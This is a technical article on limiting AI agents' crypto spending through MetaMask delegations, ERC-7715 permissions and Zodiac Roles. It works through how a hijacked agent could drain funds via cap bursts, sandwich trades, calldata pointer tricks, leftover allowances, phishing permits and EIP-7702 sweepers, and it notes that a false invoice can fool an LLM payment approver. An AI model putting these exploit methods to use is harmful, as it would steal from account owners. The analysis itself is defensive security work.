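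A delegation without caveats gives the delegate "infinite and unbounded authority", according to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*. The MetaMask browser extension therefore refuses to sign ordinary delegations that websites prepare. Websites must instead use ERC-7715 requests, which MetaMask calls Advanced Permissions, and the extension turns these into terms a person can read. The owner's account must already be a MetaMask smart account. Periodic and streaming permissions work in the regular extension from version 13.23.0, according to MetaMask's *Supported Advanced Permissions*.

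A periodic permission resets its limit at a fixed interval, while a streaming permission releases funds continuously. Each type has settings for the amount and timing, and the token versions also have a setting for the token. None has a setting for the recipient or the contract function.

A periodic permission can set the weekly limit of 5,000 USDC for the lending agent described earlier, but it can't restrict the agent to Pool A or Pool B. An attacker who took over the agent could therefore send that week's 5,000 USDC to their own address. The underlying framework already has caveats for approved targets and functions, among the 31 caveat contracts that MetaMask lists for version 1.0.0 of its tools, but no permission type lets a website request them through the extension.

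### Passing authority from one agent to another

A delegate can pass on its authority, which MetaMask calls redelegation. This suits an application that divides work among several agents, since the owner approves one request and the application shares out the permission. MetaMask's *Create a redelegation* gives the example of an application allowed to spend 10 USDC a day for a week. The application signs a second delegation that lets a swap agent spend up to 5 USDC.

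The second delegation contains a hash of the first, which links the two. To spend 4 USDC, the swap agent submits both. The manager verifies both signatures and runs the caveats of both delegations, starting with the swap agent's and ending with the owner's. It then calls the owner's account, so the tokens come from the owner and never pass through the application. The checks after execution run in the opposite order.

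The application could sign a redelegation for 1,000 USDC, but the swap agent couldn't spend that much. The owner's caveat applies to every use of the delegation chain and would reject any transfer that took the day's total above 10 USDC. The caveat also protects an owner whose application creates many agents. If three agents are allowed 5 USDC each, they and the application together still can't spend more than 10 USDC in a day.

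Redelegation can also add some limits that the ERC-7715 types lack. An application could receive a broad weekly permission and pass its agent a delegation with an extra caveat that fixes the recipient. An attacker who hijacked the agent then couldn't send the money elsewhere. The application's session key would keep the broad permission, so this works only if the application stores that key where the agent can't reach it.

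The caveats on a redelegation need as much care as the owner's. In a second MetaMask example, the application's only caveat limits the swap agent to a single use. The agent could spend the full 10 USDC in that use, because only the owner's caveat limits the amount. The sample code also swaps the two addresses, naming the agent as the delegator and the application as the delegate. The manager should reject that chain, since the agent had no authority to grant.

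Long chains are harder to review because, as MetaMask warns, a reviewer must read every caveat back to the owner's signature to know what the last agent may do. Revocation is simpler because the manager checks every delegation in a chain. If the owner disables the first one, every delegation that depends on it stops working.

MetaMask's *Delegation* also describes open delegations, which don't specify a delegate. Anyone who obtains the signed record can use it, limited only by its caveats. MetaMask considers this useful when a user wants to authorise a group or doesn't yet know the delegate's address. However, an agent that receives an open delegation must keep the record secret, and even secrecy may not protect it for long, because the record becomes visible in the public mempool when someone submits it.

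*Metamask Delegation Framework* (Yang and Legué, 2024) reports a flaw found during a two-week audit at Consensys Diligence, part of MetaMask's parent company. One of MetaMask's caveats lets an owner charge a fee for using a delegation. The user pays by attaching a second delegation, which allows the caveat's contract to collect the fee. Because pending transactions are publicly visible in the mempool, an attacker could copy this second delegation, attach it to their own transaction and get that transaction processed first. The attacker would use the owner's delegation while the original user paid for it.

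MetaMask had recommended, but not required, a caveat that tied the payment to the hash of the delegation being bought. That caveat didn't help with an open delegation, whose hash is the same for everyone. After the audit, MetaMask made the caveat compulsory and tied the payment to both the hash and the account using the delegation.

Yang and Legué also noticed that the fee's recipient briefly gains control when the payment arrives. If the recipient is a contract, it can make further calls after other caveats have run their final checks, and those calls could undo what the checks confirmed. MetaMask responded by adding a warning to its documentation. An owner who combines this fee with a balance check still has to consider which runs last.

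### Session-key modules and Coinbase's Spend Permissions

Some smart accounts support session keys without a delegation manager. The owner registers the agent's key with a validator module, and the agent signs UserOperations for the owner's account. In MetaMask's system, the agent instead acts from its own session account, and the delegation manager calls the owner's account.

The designs also differ in where they put time limits. A contributor to the ERC-7715 thread describes two modules, Alchemy's TimeRangeModule and ZeroDev's TimestampPolicy, that set one start and end time for everything a session key may do. ERC-7715 attaches expiry to each permission, so one session account could hold a trading permission that ends tonight and a subscription permission that lasts a year. A single end time is easier for an owner to understand, because the agent has no authority after it, but an owner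 who wants different periods for different tasks would need several keys.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that also makes a smart account, built Spend Permissions more narrowly, to let someone withdraw tokens. In the original design, the owner signs a record naming the spender, the token, the amount allowed per period, and the start and end times. The spender then calls a shared manager contract, which the owner's account has already authorised, and the contract transfers the tokens to the spender.

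Coinbase's Spend Permissions are enough for a subscription. The lending agent, however, would have to receive the USDC in its own account before depositing it, and the owner would depend on the agent to credit the deposit to the right person. With a suitable session-key module, the owner's account can deposit into the pool directly, so the agent never holds the tokens. To make this safe, the module has to check a target, a function and its arguments, while Spend Permissions check only who is withdrawing, how much and when. Fewer checks leave less room for mistakes in the code, but Spend Permissions give the owner no control over what the agent does with the money afterwards.

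### Phishing through permission requests

A fake trading site can request a permission in the same way as a real one. If the owner approves a periodic permission, the thief can keep taking money until the permission expires, the owner revokes it or the account is empty. The signature may not be recorded on the blockchain until the thief first uses it, so an owner who checks there straight after signing could see nothing wrong.

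ERC-7715, by Isailovic and colleagues, relies mainly on wallets to protect their owners. It requires wallets to display permissions clearly and to warn owners about dangerous ones. It also advises applications to request only the permissions they need, with a reasonable expiry time, but a phishing site will ignore that advice. ERC-7715 doesn't define a clear display or a dangerous permission, so owners have to rely on the wallet maker's judgement.

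MetaMask's confirmation screen for a periodic token transfer shows the start time, the amount and the length of each period. It can also show a "justification", a sentence that the application supplies. TokenPocket, another wallet that supports ERC-7715 requests, shows this sentence too. A dishonest site could write "Permission to transfer 10 USDC every day" in a request for 10,000. A wallet should therefore label the justification as the application's and make its own figures much more prominent.

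Users can also misjudge accurate figures. One of MetaMask's sample requests asks for 0.1 USDC per second, a rate that looks small but comes to 8,640 USDC a day. The sample sets a maximum of 2 USDC, but the maximum is optional and there is no limit by default. Showing the total for a day and for the whole life of the permission would make the risk much easier to see.

The owner also needs to know who is requesting permission. The "to" field contains the address of a session account, which is usually new and meaningless to a person. A participant in the ERC-7715 thread asked how a wallet can identify an application and later confirm that it is dealing with the same one. The current request format has no field for identifying the application. A browser wallet can show the website's address, but this helps less when an agent sends the request from a server or through a chat window.

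A comment in the discussion of *ERC-8395*, a separate proposal for delegated web requests, sensibly suggests showing in plain language which application or service receives the permission, what the recipient can do with it, how long it lasts, and whether the recipient can pass it on. ERC-7715 requests include the duration only if the application adds an expiry rule. The ERC-7715 draft has no standard rule on redelegation, so an owner who approves one application may not learn that several agents will share the permission.

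In the forum post that opened the discussion of *ERC 7710*, Dan Finlay of MetaMask proposed that a website state the kind of asset it needs and let the user choose what to share, much as a person picks a file to upload. Websites usually learn a user's address first and can then look up what the user owns, which helps a phishing site ask for the most valuable assets. Having to choose would also make people less likely to approve requests out of habit.

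ERC-7715 adopts part of this idea. The application still proposes the permission and its figures, but it can leave the account blank, and the owner can edit the amount unless the application sets the adjustment flag to false. A wallet could treat a false flag as a warning sign when the amount is large or the expiry is missing.

The newer text of ERC-7710 advises applications to consider "retry logic with escalating permission requests" when a delegation fails, which could make habitual approval worse. A person using a website might see one extra prompt, but an agent that runs all day could send many, each asking for a little more than the last, until the owner approves one without reading it. Wallet makers can reduce this risk by limiting how often an application may ask and by showing how each new request differs from the permission already granted.

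## Which limits a contract can enforce, and how much loss they allow

A contract can check a proposed call's target, ether amount and calldata against limits the owner has set. It can also read balances, the time and its own earlier records from the ledger. MetaMask's caveats and Zodiac Roles, a permission module for Safe accounts, both work this way. Gnosis Guild released the first version of Zodiac Roles in late 2022 and later rewrote it, adding more detailed conditions and spending allowances.

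Zodiac Roles already restricts people who manage large treasuries. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers readable names for blockchain addresses, uses it to limit what the firm karpatkey can do with the ENS endowment. ENS's *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions* proposed moving to a rewritten version of the module, partly because the new version can restrict a wider range of functions. An owner could give an AI agent a role in the same way.

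### What each limit checks

| Limit | What the code checks | What it stores between calls | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target contract | The address the account will call | Nothing | Other functions of that contract, and calls it makes to other contracts |
| Function | The first four bytes of calldata | Nothing | Harmful arguments, including other calls packed inside them |
| Argument value | A chosen part of the calldata | Nothing | Every argument the owner left free |
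| Recipient | The address that receives tokens or credit | Nothing | Repeated payments to the same address |
| Amount per transfer | The amount argument or the attached ether | Nothing | Repetition |
| Amount per period | The new amount plus the period's total so far | The current period and its running total | Bursts where two periods meet |
| Number of calls | The count so far | The count | The size of each call |
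| Expiry | The block's time or number | Nothing | Anything done earlier, including allowances that remain |
| Balance change | A balance before and after execution | Nothing once the transaction ends | Losses in other tokens, and small losses that add up |

A check that stores nothing cannot take earlier calls into account, so a cap of 100 USDC per transfer does not limit the total unless the owner also limits the number of calls. A limit of ten calls would cap the total at 1,000 USDC. Code that keeps a count or a running total must write to the ledger each time, which costs gas.

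MetaMask and Zodiac Roles check arguments differently. In MetaMask's *Caveats reference*, the calldata caveat takes a position and the bytes that must appear there. The calldata for a USDC transfer has four bytes for the function, 32 for the recipient and 32 for the amount, so an owner can limit transfers to one address by requiring that address in the recipient's 32 bytes. The caveat checks only for an exact match, so a maximum amount needs a separate caveat.

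Zodiac Roles decodes the calldata into its separate arguments. According to Gnosis Guild's *Conditions*, the owner builds a tree of conditions that matches the structure of those arguments. A condition can require a number below a maximum, test every item in a list, or accept either of two values. One example lets a role swap ether and the stablecoin DAI in either direction, in one pool on the Balancer exchange. The tokens must come from the owner's account and return to it. But the example sets no condition on the minimum amount the pool must return, so a hijacked agent could accept a very bad price.

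It is easy to get the units wrong in any of these figures. In MetaMask's sample code for a total cap on ether, a comment gives the cap as 0.00001 ether, but the code sets it to 10^16 wei, or 0.01 ether. A developer who copied the sample and trusted the comment would grant a thousand times more ether than intended.

A balance check tests the result of a call. MetaMask's version can require an address's balance to rise by at least a stated amount, or to fall by no more than a stated amount. It covers every way that token can leave the account during the call. But the limit resets with each use, so a maximum fall of 100 USDC still allows a loss of 10,000 USDC over 100 uses.

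### How much a daily spending cap allows

Suppose an agent may spend up to 500 USDC in each fixed 24-hour window for 30 days. If the permission starts and ends at window boundaries, the agent can spend at most 30 × 500 = 15,000 USDC in total. If the windows reset at midnight, an attacker who takes over the agent could spend 500 USDC at 23:58 and another 500 at 00:02. The account would lose 1,000 USDC in four minutes without breaking the daily cap.

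Consensys Diligence's *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025* (2025), an audit, includes the code for MetaMask's periodic caps. The contract stores the number of the period in which the agent last made a transfer and the total transferred in that period. When a transfer arrives in a new period, the contract resets the total to zero, so unused amounts don't carry forward. It then adds the new transfer to the total, or rejects it if the total would exceed the cap.

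The total can exceed 15,000 USDC if the permission expires partway through a window. If windows start at midnight and the permission runs from noon on the first day to noon 30 days later, it overlaps 31 windows and allows 15,500 USDC. MetaMask's periodic cap also has no built-in end date. The auditors recommended an optional deadline, but MetaMask said the omission was intentional because owners can add a time caveat. Without that caveat, the same cap allows 182,500 USDC in a year.

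Each delegation keeps its own running total of spending. If the owner signs a replacement with the same 500 USDC daily cap but forgets to disable the old delegation, the agent can use both and spend 1,000 USDC a day. Zodiac Roles gives each allowance a key that several conditions can refer to, so an owner can make different functions share one allowance.

A true rolling limit would prevent the agent from spending more than 500 USDC in any 24-hour period. To enforce this exactly, the contract would need a record of every payment in the previous 24 hours. A refilling allowance requires less data. According to Gnosis Guild, Zodiac Roles stores an unused balance and the time of its last refill. When the agent spends, the module adds whatever has accrued since the last refill, up to a maximum, and subtracts the payment.

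An owner could set a maximum of 500 USDC and a refill of 20 USDC an hour. An attacker could then take 520 USDC within minutes by emptying the balance just before a refill and taking the refill straight afterwards. Over 30 days, the attacker could take at most 500 + 720 × 20 = 14,900 USDC. The monthly total is almost the same as under the fixed windows, but the largest sudden loss is about half as big.

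A streaming cap can allow a larger loss after an agent has been idle. MetaMask's sample cap for tokens releases one token immediately and then 0.00001 a second, up to a maximum of ten. If the agent spends nothing for about 10.4 days, all ten tokens can be spent in a single transfer. This suits a salary or subscription, where the recipient has earned the accumulated amount. It is riskier for a trading agent, because an attacker gains more by taking over an inactive one.

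### How repeated trades multiply a small loss

A trading agent can lose money through swaps its permission allows, without sending any to a thief. Suppose the permission allows any swap that returns tokens worth at least 99% of those sold. The account starts with 10,000 USDC, and the agent swaps the full balance back and forth between USDC and ether, losing 1% each time. After 100 swaps, the account holds 10,000 × 0.99^100, or about 3,660 USDC.

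Each of those swaps passes the slippage check. At one swap per block on Ethereum, the sequence takes about 20 minutes, but it could take less if the permission allows several swaps in one transaction.

A cap on turnover, the total value of tokens sold, gives a much better bound. Let s be the slippage limit and v₁, v₂, and so on be the value sold in each swap, measured at the reference price at that moment. A swap of value v returns tokens worth at least (1 − s)v, so it loses at most sv. Adding the losses from n swaps gives:

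total loss ≤ sv₁ + sv₂ + … + svₙ = s × (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

The loss is at most the slippage limit times turnover. In the example, turnover over the 100 swaps is about 634,000 USDC. One percent of this is about 6,340 USDC, which matches the fall from 10,000 to 3,660 USDC.

If the owner caps turnover at 20,000 USDC a day, the daily loss from slippage is at most 1% × 20,000 = 200 USDC. The agent could swap 10,000 USDC, then the remaining 9,900, and then 100 more, losing 100, 99 and 1 USDC. A long series of bad trades could still lose up to 6,000 USDC over 30 days, but the cap gives the owner far more time to notice them.

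This bound relies on several assumptions:

- The reference price is accurate when the swap runs, and an attacker can't manipulate it.
- The full output of every swap returns to the owner's account.
- The 1% includes exchange fees. Gas is a separate cost.
- The turnover cap counts every swap in both directions, and the agent has no other permission that lets it trade.
- The loss means the difference in value at the time of the trade. If the agent buys a token that later falls by half, the slippage limit doesn't cover that loss.

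Counting turnover in both directions takes care because the amounts are in different tokens. A cap on USDC sold doesn't count swaps from ether to USDC. At a price of $3,000, an owner could set separate daily caps of 10,000 USDC and 3.33 ether, but the ether cap would be worth twice as much if the price doubled. To enforce a single dollar cap, the contract would have to convert each amount using a price feed. Fixed windows have the same weakness as in the spending example. An agent could trade 40,000 USDC within minutes, just before and just after a window resets, and lose 400 USDC.

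### Where the reference price comes from

The worst reference price is the one in the pool where the agent is about to trade. In the earlier pool of 100 ether and 300,000 USDC, an agent selling one ether would normally receive about 2,970 USDC. An attacker can first sell 100 ether to the pool, which leaves it with 200 ether and 150,000 USDC and lowers the price to 750 USDC per ether.

The agent then sells its one ether for about 746 USDC. This is within 1% of the pool's current price, so a check against that price passes. Finally, the attacker buys back the 100 ether. Ignoring fees, the attacker makes about 2,224 USDC, the same amount the owner loses compared with an undisturbed trade.

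A hijacked agent makes a sandwich attack easier to arrange. Consensys Diligence's *MetaMask DeleGator* (2024), an earlier audit, warns that a delegate can choose when to use a delegation and can change the blockchain's state first. The delegate can therefore carry out the attack itself, instead of waiting for someone else to spot a pending trade.

A price feed from outside the pool is harder to manipulate but may be out of date. If the feed is 2% behind the market, a 1% limit may block fair trades or accept unfair ones, and an attacker can wait until the error helps most. A fixed minimum, such as 2,950 USDC per ether, needs no feed but offers little protection after the market rises to $4,000.

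The newer Zodiac Roles documentation describes a condition that compares two values in the calldata, such as the amount sold and the minimum amount the agent will accept. A separate contract can use prices to convert both to a common unit. The condition checks only what the agent requests, so the exchange must still enforce the minimum. A balance check after the trade adds a second safeguard.

MetaMask's swap contract for delegations requires MetaMask's own service to sign the details of each swap, and it rejects expired signatures. In the 2025 audit, Consensys Diligence found that the contract did not check the amount returned by the swap and recommended adding a minimum. MetaMask declined, saying that it trusted its service to supply suitable data, including slippage. The auditors noted that MetaMask's separate exchange contract should already apply a minimum, but the owner depends on MetaMask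 to set it properly.

The auditors also found that a delegate could reuse the same signed swap details until they expired. MetaMask considered this acceptable because it only needed to confirm that the data came from its service. But each reuse can add to the owner's loss, so the owner still needs a limit on the number of swaps or the total amount traded.

### Limits that leave gaps when combined

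MetaMask's periodic cap on ether shows why owners have to consider a delegation's limits together. The code in the 2025 audit checks how much ether is attached to a call, but not the call's target or calldata. If an owner signs a delegation whose only caveat is a cap of 0.1 ether a day, the agent could still transfer the account's entire USDC balance, because it can call the USDC contract with no ether attached and stay under the cap.

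The newer MetaMask caveat for several tokens closes this gap. It accepts ether transfers only if the calldata is empty and token transfers only if the call uses the standard transfer function, and it rejects batches. Consensys Diligence pointed out that the older caps checked calls less consistently, and MetaMask replied that owners could combine them with caveats on the calldata. This works, but an owner who sees only "0.1 ether a day" may not realise they need the extra caveat.

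Stricter code can also block normal DeFi use. MetaMask's periodic token caps allow only calls to the transfer function, so under such a cap the lending agent can't approve Pool B or call its deposit function from the owner's account. Adding those functions to a list of allowed functions in the same delegation doesn't help, because a call must pass every caveat, including the cap. The owner needs a different set of limits to allow these calls.

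Suppose the owner uses Zodiac Roles to let this agent lend up to 5,000 USDC a week. The agent needs permission for three functions:

| Function | Conditions the owner needs |
|---|---|
| Approve on the USDC contract | The spender is Pool A or Pool B, and the amount is no more than the planned deposit |
| Deposit on either pool | The token is USDC, the pool credits the owner's account, and the amount fits the weekly allowance |
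| Withdraw on either pool | The pool sends the tokens to the owner's account |

Leaving out one condition can defeat the others. If the permission doesn't restrict which account a deposit credits, an attacker can deposit the owner's 5,000 USDC and have it credited to the attacker's account, even though the target, function and amount are all within the rules. If the permission doesn't restrict who receives a withdrawal, the loss can be much larger than 5,000 USDC, because the attacker can withdraw deposits from earlier weeks.

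Separate lists of targets and functions can also permit combinations that the owner never considered. Suppose an agent needs to approve USDC for a lending pool and transfer a reward token to the owner's savings account. An owner using MetaMask's caveats might allow two targets, USDC and the reward token, and two functions, approve and transfer. These lists permit all four combinations, so the agent can also transfer USDC. The owner can avoid this by giving each task its own delegation.

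Some contracts have a function that accepts a list of other calls and runs them, so checking only that function's name does not show which calls it will run. Zodiac Roles can inspect a call packed inside an argument. An example from Gnosis Guild permits a packed call only if it claims rewards from a particular contract for the owner's account. MetaMask has caveats that fix the target, ether amount and calldata of every call in a batch, which is safer but means the agent cannot vary any of these values.

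A balance check also misses token approvals, because an approval doesn't change any balance. If the agent approves a hostile contract to spend a million USDC, that contract can still withdraw tokens after the agent's permission has expired. The permission therefore needs conditions on both the spender and the amount approved.

The ENS endowment has used such allowances alongside its role permissions. *Self Audit*, which covers an update to karpatkey's permissions, lists approvals that let the SushiSwap exchange's routing contract withdraw four tokens, including USDC and DAI. A role can restrict how karpatkey calls that router, but it doesn't restrict how the router uses an existing allowance when someone else calls it. In *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, coltron.eth later proposed revoking token permissions that the endowment no longer needed and disabling the first version of its Roles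 module.

A limit on who may use a delegation can also be bypassed. In an example from MetaMask's documentation, Alice names Bob as the only permitted user. If Bob's account supports delegations, he can authorise Carol to act through it. Alice's caveat still passes because the contract identifies Bob's account as the user. The limit works only if the named account can't delegate in this way.

### Flaws in the enforcement code

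Some limits have failed because of mistakes in their code. The earlier audit by Consensys Diligence found that MetaMask's balance check could count the same payment twice. Suppose two delegations in a chain each required Alice's balance to rise by 100 USDC. Before the call, the contract saved her starting balance twice in the same place. After one payment of 100 USDC, it compared her new balance with that starting figure for each delegation, so both checks passed even though she should have received 200 USDC.

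The contract had a lock meant to prevent this, but it keyed the lock by the delegation's hash and the saved balance by Alice's address and the token. Two delegations therefore had separate locks but shared one saved balance. Giving the lock the same key as the balance would not have solved every case, because another delegation manager could still count the same payment.

The auditors also described a way to fake the payment. If another contract owes Alice 100 USDC and lets anyone trigger the payment, an attacker can trigger it during the delegated call. Her balance then rises by the required amount, even though the attacker has paid nothing. The same trick could weaken a minimum-return check on a trade, because an attacker might take the trade's output and cover the shortfall with rewards that already belonged to the owner.

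To fix both problems, Consensys Diligence proposed receiving each payment at a new address that the owner uses for nothing else. MetaMask's current balance caveats let the owner choose which address to check, but they don't require a new one. The fix doesn't suit every use, because a trading agent's output usually has to return to the owner's main account, where other payments can arrive.

In October 2024, Rai Yang and Sergii Kravchenko raised a related concern about two newer caveats that checked balances of non-fungible tokens, such as digital collectibles. A contract called during one operation can sometimes start a second before the first has finished, and the second might change the balance unexpectedly and satisfy the check. MetaMask acknowledged the finding, but the audit lists no code fix. Yang and Kravchenko advised users to be especially careful when relying only on a change in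 balance.

A different flaw affected checks on arguments of variable length, such as text and lists. The call contains a pointer to where the data begins, in the place where an owner would expect the argument itself. An attacker can leave the approved text in its usual position, put different text elsewhere and change the pointer. MetaMask's caveat compares the bytes in the usual position and finds a match, but the target contract follows the pointer and reads the other text.

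Consensys Diligence found that an attacker could completely bypass a simple restriction in this way. MetaMask now recommends using this caveat only for arguments of fixed length, such as numbers and addresses. The text example on its reference page is still safe because it compares all the argument data from the beginning, including the pointer. Zodiac Roles avoids this problem by following the pointer when it decodes the argument, as long as the owner describes the argument's type correctly.

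Bugs can also block transactions that the owner meant to allow. MetaMask's cap for several tokens originally searched its list from the start each time. In the 2025 audit, Consensys Diligence warned that searching a list of 100 tokens might use so much gas that the agent couldn't move those near the end. It rated the problem as major but did not publish a gas measurement showing that a real transaction would fail. MetaMask fixed the problem by making the agent supply the token's position in the list.

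The same contract also doesn't detect token transfers that fail without reverting. By then it has already counted the payment toward the cap, so an agent could use up its daily 500 USDC on payments that never arrived. MetaMask responded with a warning in its documentation. Gnosis Guild's *General Concepts* explains that Zodiac Roles updates an allowance only after a call succeeds. That also protects the quota when a transaction reverts, but a token transfer that fails without reverting could still count against it.

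### Checkable facts and the owner's judgement

Contracts can check many facts besides the amount and recipient. Aragon's *Permission Conditions*, written for software that runs blockchain organisations, lists the caller, the arguments, the time, token ownership, registry entries and market data from an oracle service. A rule can combine these, for example by allowing only trades in tokens from an approved registry, at no worse than 1% below a given price.

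A contract cannot directly check a rule like "only make sensible trades", because what is sensible depends on the owner's goals and on what might happen next. Even a trade at a perfect price can be foolish if the owner needs the money for rent tomorrow. In the earlier example, all 100 swaps met the 1% rule, but no owner would want an agent to make them. The turnover cap turns part of that judgement into a number that a contract can check.

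A turnover cap can also block useful trades. Suppose the account holds $50,000 of a token whose price is collapsing. With a cap of $20,000 a day, the agent can't sell the whole holding on the first day. A cap of $50,000 would let it sell everything in one trade, but would also raise the possible daily slippage loss to $500. The owner has to decide which risk matters more, and the answer may change with the market.

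The narrowest permission lets the agent make one exact call, once. The contract can then enforce almost everything the owner specified, but the agent can decide only when to act. Broader permissions let an agent respond to changing prices and new lending pools, which is usually why owners use an agent. They also need regular maintenance; the ENS proposal from coltron.eth was the eighth update to karpatkey's permissions, and it added trading in two new tokens and removed old permissions.

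A limit on total losses may be closer to what owners want. Spectra's *Access control and roles* describes investment vaults whose owners can set a maximum drawdown, meaning a fall in value from an earlier peak. To enforce this limit, a contract has to value everything the account holds, so it again depends on reliable prices. The fall alone also doesn't show whether the cause was a bad decision or a general market crash. Spectra's vaults combine Zodiac Roles with a module that delays some actions so that people have time to step in. The delay works for changes to a vault's settings but may be too long for a trade.

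Some developers are trying to make the contract's check depend on a judgement about the payment's purpose. Exequatur, a project described on HackQuest, has a language model compare a proposed payment with the owner's request and the text the agent read. If the model approves, the service signs a statement tied to the exact target, amount and calldata. A caveat contract checks the signature before the payment can proceed and accepts each signature only once.

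This design stops an agent from getting approval for one payment and then making another. But the contract checks only that the approved service signed the verdict. If a false invoice leads the model to identify a thief as the owner's supplier, the signature is still valid and the payment goes through. An ordinary spending cap in the same delegation would still limit the loss, without any information about the invoice.

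## Approvals and account delegations that grant more than the owner intended

The contract limits described so far apply when someone asks the owner's account to make a call. A token allowance bypasses them because the spender withdraws the tokens by calling the token's contract, without a call from the owner's account. A malicious account delegation does more damage because it replaces the code that enforces the limits. An owner can grant either with a single signature, and neither expires on its own.

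### How a token allowance works

The USDC contract stores an allowance for each pair of owner and spender, which is the amount the spender may still withdraw. After the lending agent approves Pool B for 5,000 USDC, the pool calls transferFrom, which checks the allowance, moves the tokens and subtracts the amount moved from the allowance.

Many applications instead request an unlimited allowance, which is the largest number the field can hold (2^256 − 1) and far more than any ordinary token's supply. With exact allowances, an owner who makes ten deposits must approve ten times and pay gas each time, while an unlimited allowance takes one approval. Many token contracts don't subtract withdrawals from an allowance of this size, so it never runs out. The convenience of approving once matters less for smart accounts and upgraded key accounts, which can batch the approval and the deposit under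 one signature whether the allowance is exact or unlimited.

An unlimited allowance also covers tokens that arrive later. An owner who deposits 5,000 USDC today and receives 60,000 next month has exposed all 60,000 to Pool B. If a bug lets outsiders choose whose tokens the pool withdraws, or if the pool's operators can replace its code, the money can be stolen without further action by the owner or the agent.

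Lowering an allowance carries its own small risk. If the owner changes Pool B's allowance from 5,000 to 1,000 USDC, a hostile spender who sees the pending transaction can withdraw 5,000 before the change and another 1,000 after it. The owner can avoid the second loss by setting the allowance to zero and checking for withdrawals before granting the new amount.

### Permits signed off the blockchain

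Some tokens, including USDC, also accept a permit, which is a signed message that creates an allowance. The permit specifies the owner, the spender, the amount, a nonce and a deadline. Anyone can submit it to the token contract, which verifies the signature and records the allowance. The owner therefore doesn't need to send a transaction or hold ether for gas.

A phishing site can present a permit as a login message, then submit the signed permit and withdraw the tokens in a single transaction. Qi and colleagues list permits and unlimited approvals among the established targets of blockchain phishing, and point out that users can't easily interpret the low-level effects of what they sign.

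The deadline limits only the time for submitting the permit, so it offers less protection than its name implies. An unlimited permit submitted within its ten-minute deadline creates an allowance that may still exist years later.

Permits can also let an agent bypass its spending limits. A session key can't produce the owner key's signature, but some token contracts call a smart account's code to check whether a signature is valid. If that code accepts the session key's signature on a permit, the agent can create an allowance without making a call from the account, and a spending cap enforced only on the account's calls would not apply. The account's developers therefore have to reject session-key signatures on permits or check them against the same limits.

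### Allowances that outlast the session key

On 1 March, an owner gives the lending agent a 30-day session key that caps deposits at 5,000 USDC a week, but forgets to limit the amount in the approve function. The next day, the agent gives Pool B an unlimited allowance and deposits 5,000 USDC. The session key expires on 31 March, after which the account rejects everything the agent signs.

Pool B's allowance is unaffected. The USDC contract records the owner's account and Pool B, but not which key requested the allowance. If an attacker finds a flaw in Pool B in August, they can withdraw whatever USDC the account then holds, and the weekly cap won't apply. Disabling the session key early would not have prevented this.

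Cancelling an allowance takes a separate call for each token and spender. An agent that has tried twenty pools with three tokens could leave sixty allowances behind. It is safer for the agent to approve the exact amount, deposit it and reset the allowance to zero in one batch, though this uses some extra gas. The permission should require this, because an agent left to reset the allowance later may stop working before it does.

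### What one EIP-7702 signature can expose

An authorisation tuple, the signed record that points a key account at contract code, grants much more than an allowance.

| What the owner signs | What a thief can reach | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An approval transaction | One token, up to the stated amount | Until the spender uses it up or the owner changes it |
| A permit | One token, up to the stated amount | As for an approval, once someone submits it before the deadline |
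| An authorisation tuple | Ether, every token the account can transfer, and the account's powers over other contracts | Until a new tuple replaces or clears the code |

Qi and colleagues tested the attack on a local network, which they had to patch because its software didn't support EIP-7702 transactions. The victim's account started with almost 10,000 test ether and 2,000 test tokens. They attached a contract that would steal from the account whenever anything called it, even with empty calldata, and triggered it in three ways:

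1. The victim sent 0.1 ether to their own address. The contract took all the tokens and left only about 0.0066 ether.
2. The attacker called the account, and the contract took the remaining ether.
3. An unrelated contract sent the account another 0.1 ether, which the malicious contract forwarded to the attacker.

The second route matters most because the attacker can use it as soon as the code is in place, without waiting for the victim to act. The first route is narrower than Qi and colleagues claim. Nodes run an account's attached code only when something calls that account, not, as they write, whenever the victim sends a transaction to another contract. Their experiment tested only a payment from the victim's account to itself.

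The researchers also signed one tuple with a chain identifier of zero and submitted it on three test networks, having arranged for the contract's address and the victim's nonce to match on all three. Every network accepted the tuple, and the attacker emptied the account on each.

A hijacked account's powers over other contracts can be worth more than its balance. *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts* (Huang, Liu et al.) describes a case on BNB Smart Chain in which malicious code was added to an account that controlled other contracts. The code used the account's owner rights to make those contracts sell CSM tokens at a poor price, so that the attacker could buy them cheaply. The attacker manipulated 11 similar contracts.

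Even code that isn't malicious can grant too much. Some older wallet contracts record their owner in setup code that runs only at deployment. An account delegation doesn't run that code, so the owner field stays empty in the upgraded account and a stranger may be able to claim ownership. Huang and colleagues also found 500 delegated addresses with no code at all. An attacker can calculate a contract's address in advance, get the owner to sign a delegation to it while it is still empty and looks harmless, and deploy malicious code there later.

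An agent with only a session key can't sign an authorisation tuple, because signing one requires the account's original private key. A hijacked agent therefore couldn't replace the account's code this way, though it could still create a dangerous allowance if its permission allowed it.

### How researchers identified sweeper contracts

Two large studies measure how often attackers use account delegations. Both cover wallets in general and do not identify AI agents, so their figures can't show how often this happens to agents' accounts.

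Li and colleagues looked for one kind of theft on Ethereum, in which attached code automatically forwards incoming ether to someone else. They call a contract that does this a sweeper. Their software first reconstructed the history of each account's delegations, then flagged a transaction if it met five rules:

1. It sent ether with empty calldata, as an ordinary payment does.
2. Running it caused another transfer of ether.
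3. The recipient had an active account delegation at the time.
4. The second transfer came from the recipient's account.
5. It went to an address other than the original sender or the recipient.

If Alice sends Bob one ether and Bob's account immediately passes it to Carol, the transaction meets all five criteria. Li and colleagues found 20,443 such transactions between May 2025 and the end of February 2026, involving 508 contracts. Three experts examined the code of all 508 contracts and one transaction from each, and agreed that every case was malicious. The researchers then classified every delegation to those contracts as malicious, whether or not a theft followed.

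The expert checks are good evidence that the contracts forward ether. They are weaker evidence of theft, because an owner could use similar code to send deposits to their own savings account, and neither the rules nor the code shows who controls the receiving address. The evidence of leaked keys described below makes theft much more likely for the contracts with the most delegations. The method also misses some attacks, including token thefts and sweepers that had not yet received any ether.

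Huang and colleagues instead searched the contracts' code for a function that runs when ether or tokens arrive and leads to an outgoing transfer. This method can identify a sweeper before its first theft. They found 793 malicious contracts of this type on seven networks, using data up to 15 July 2025.

### What the delegation counts measure

Li and colleagues tied an average of roughly 70% of delegations to sweepers over ten months. In their data, the share depends heavily on the month and on the unit of counting.

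| Unit | Tied to sweepers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegations, all ten months | 4,668,209 | 6,680,498 | 69.9% |
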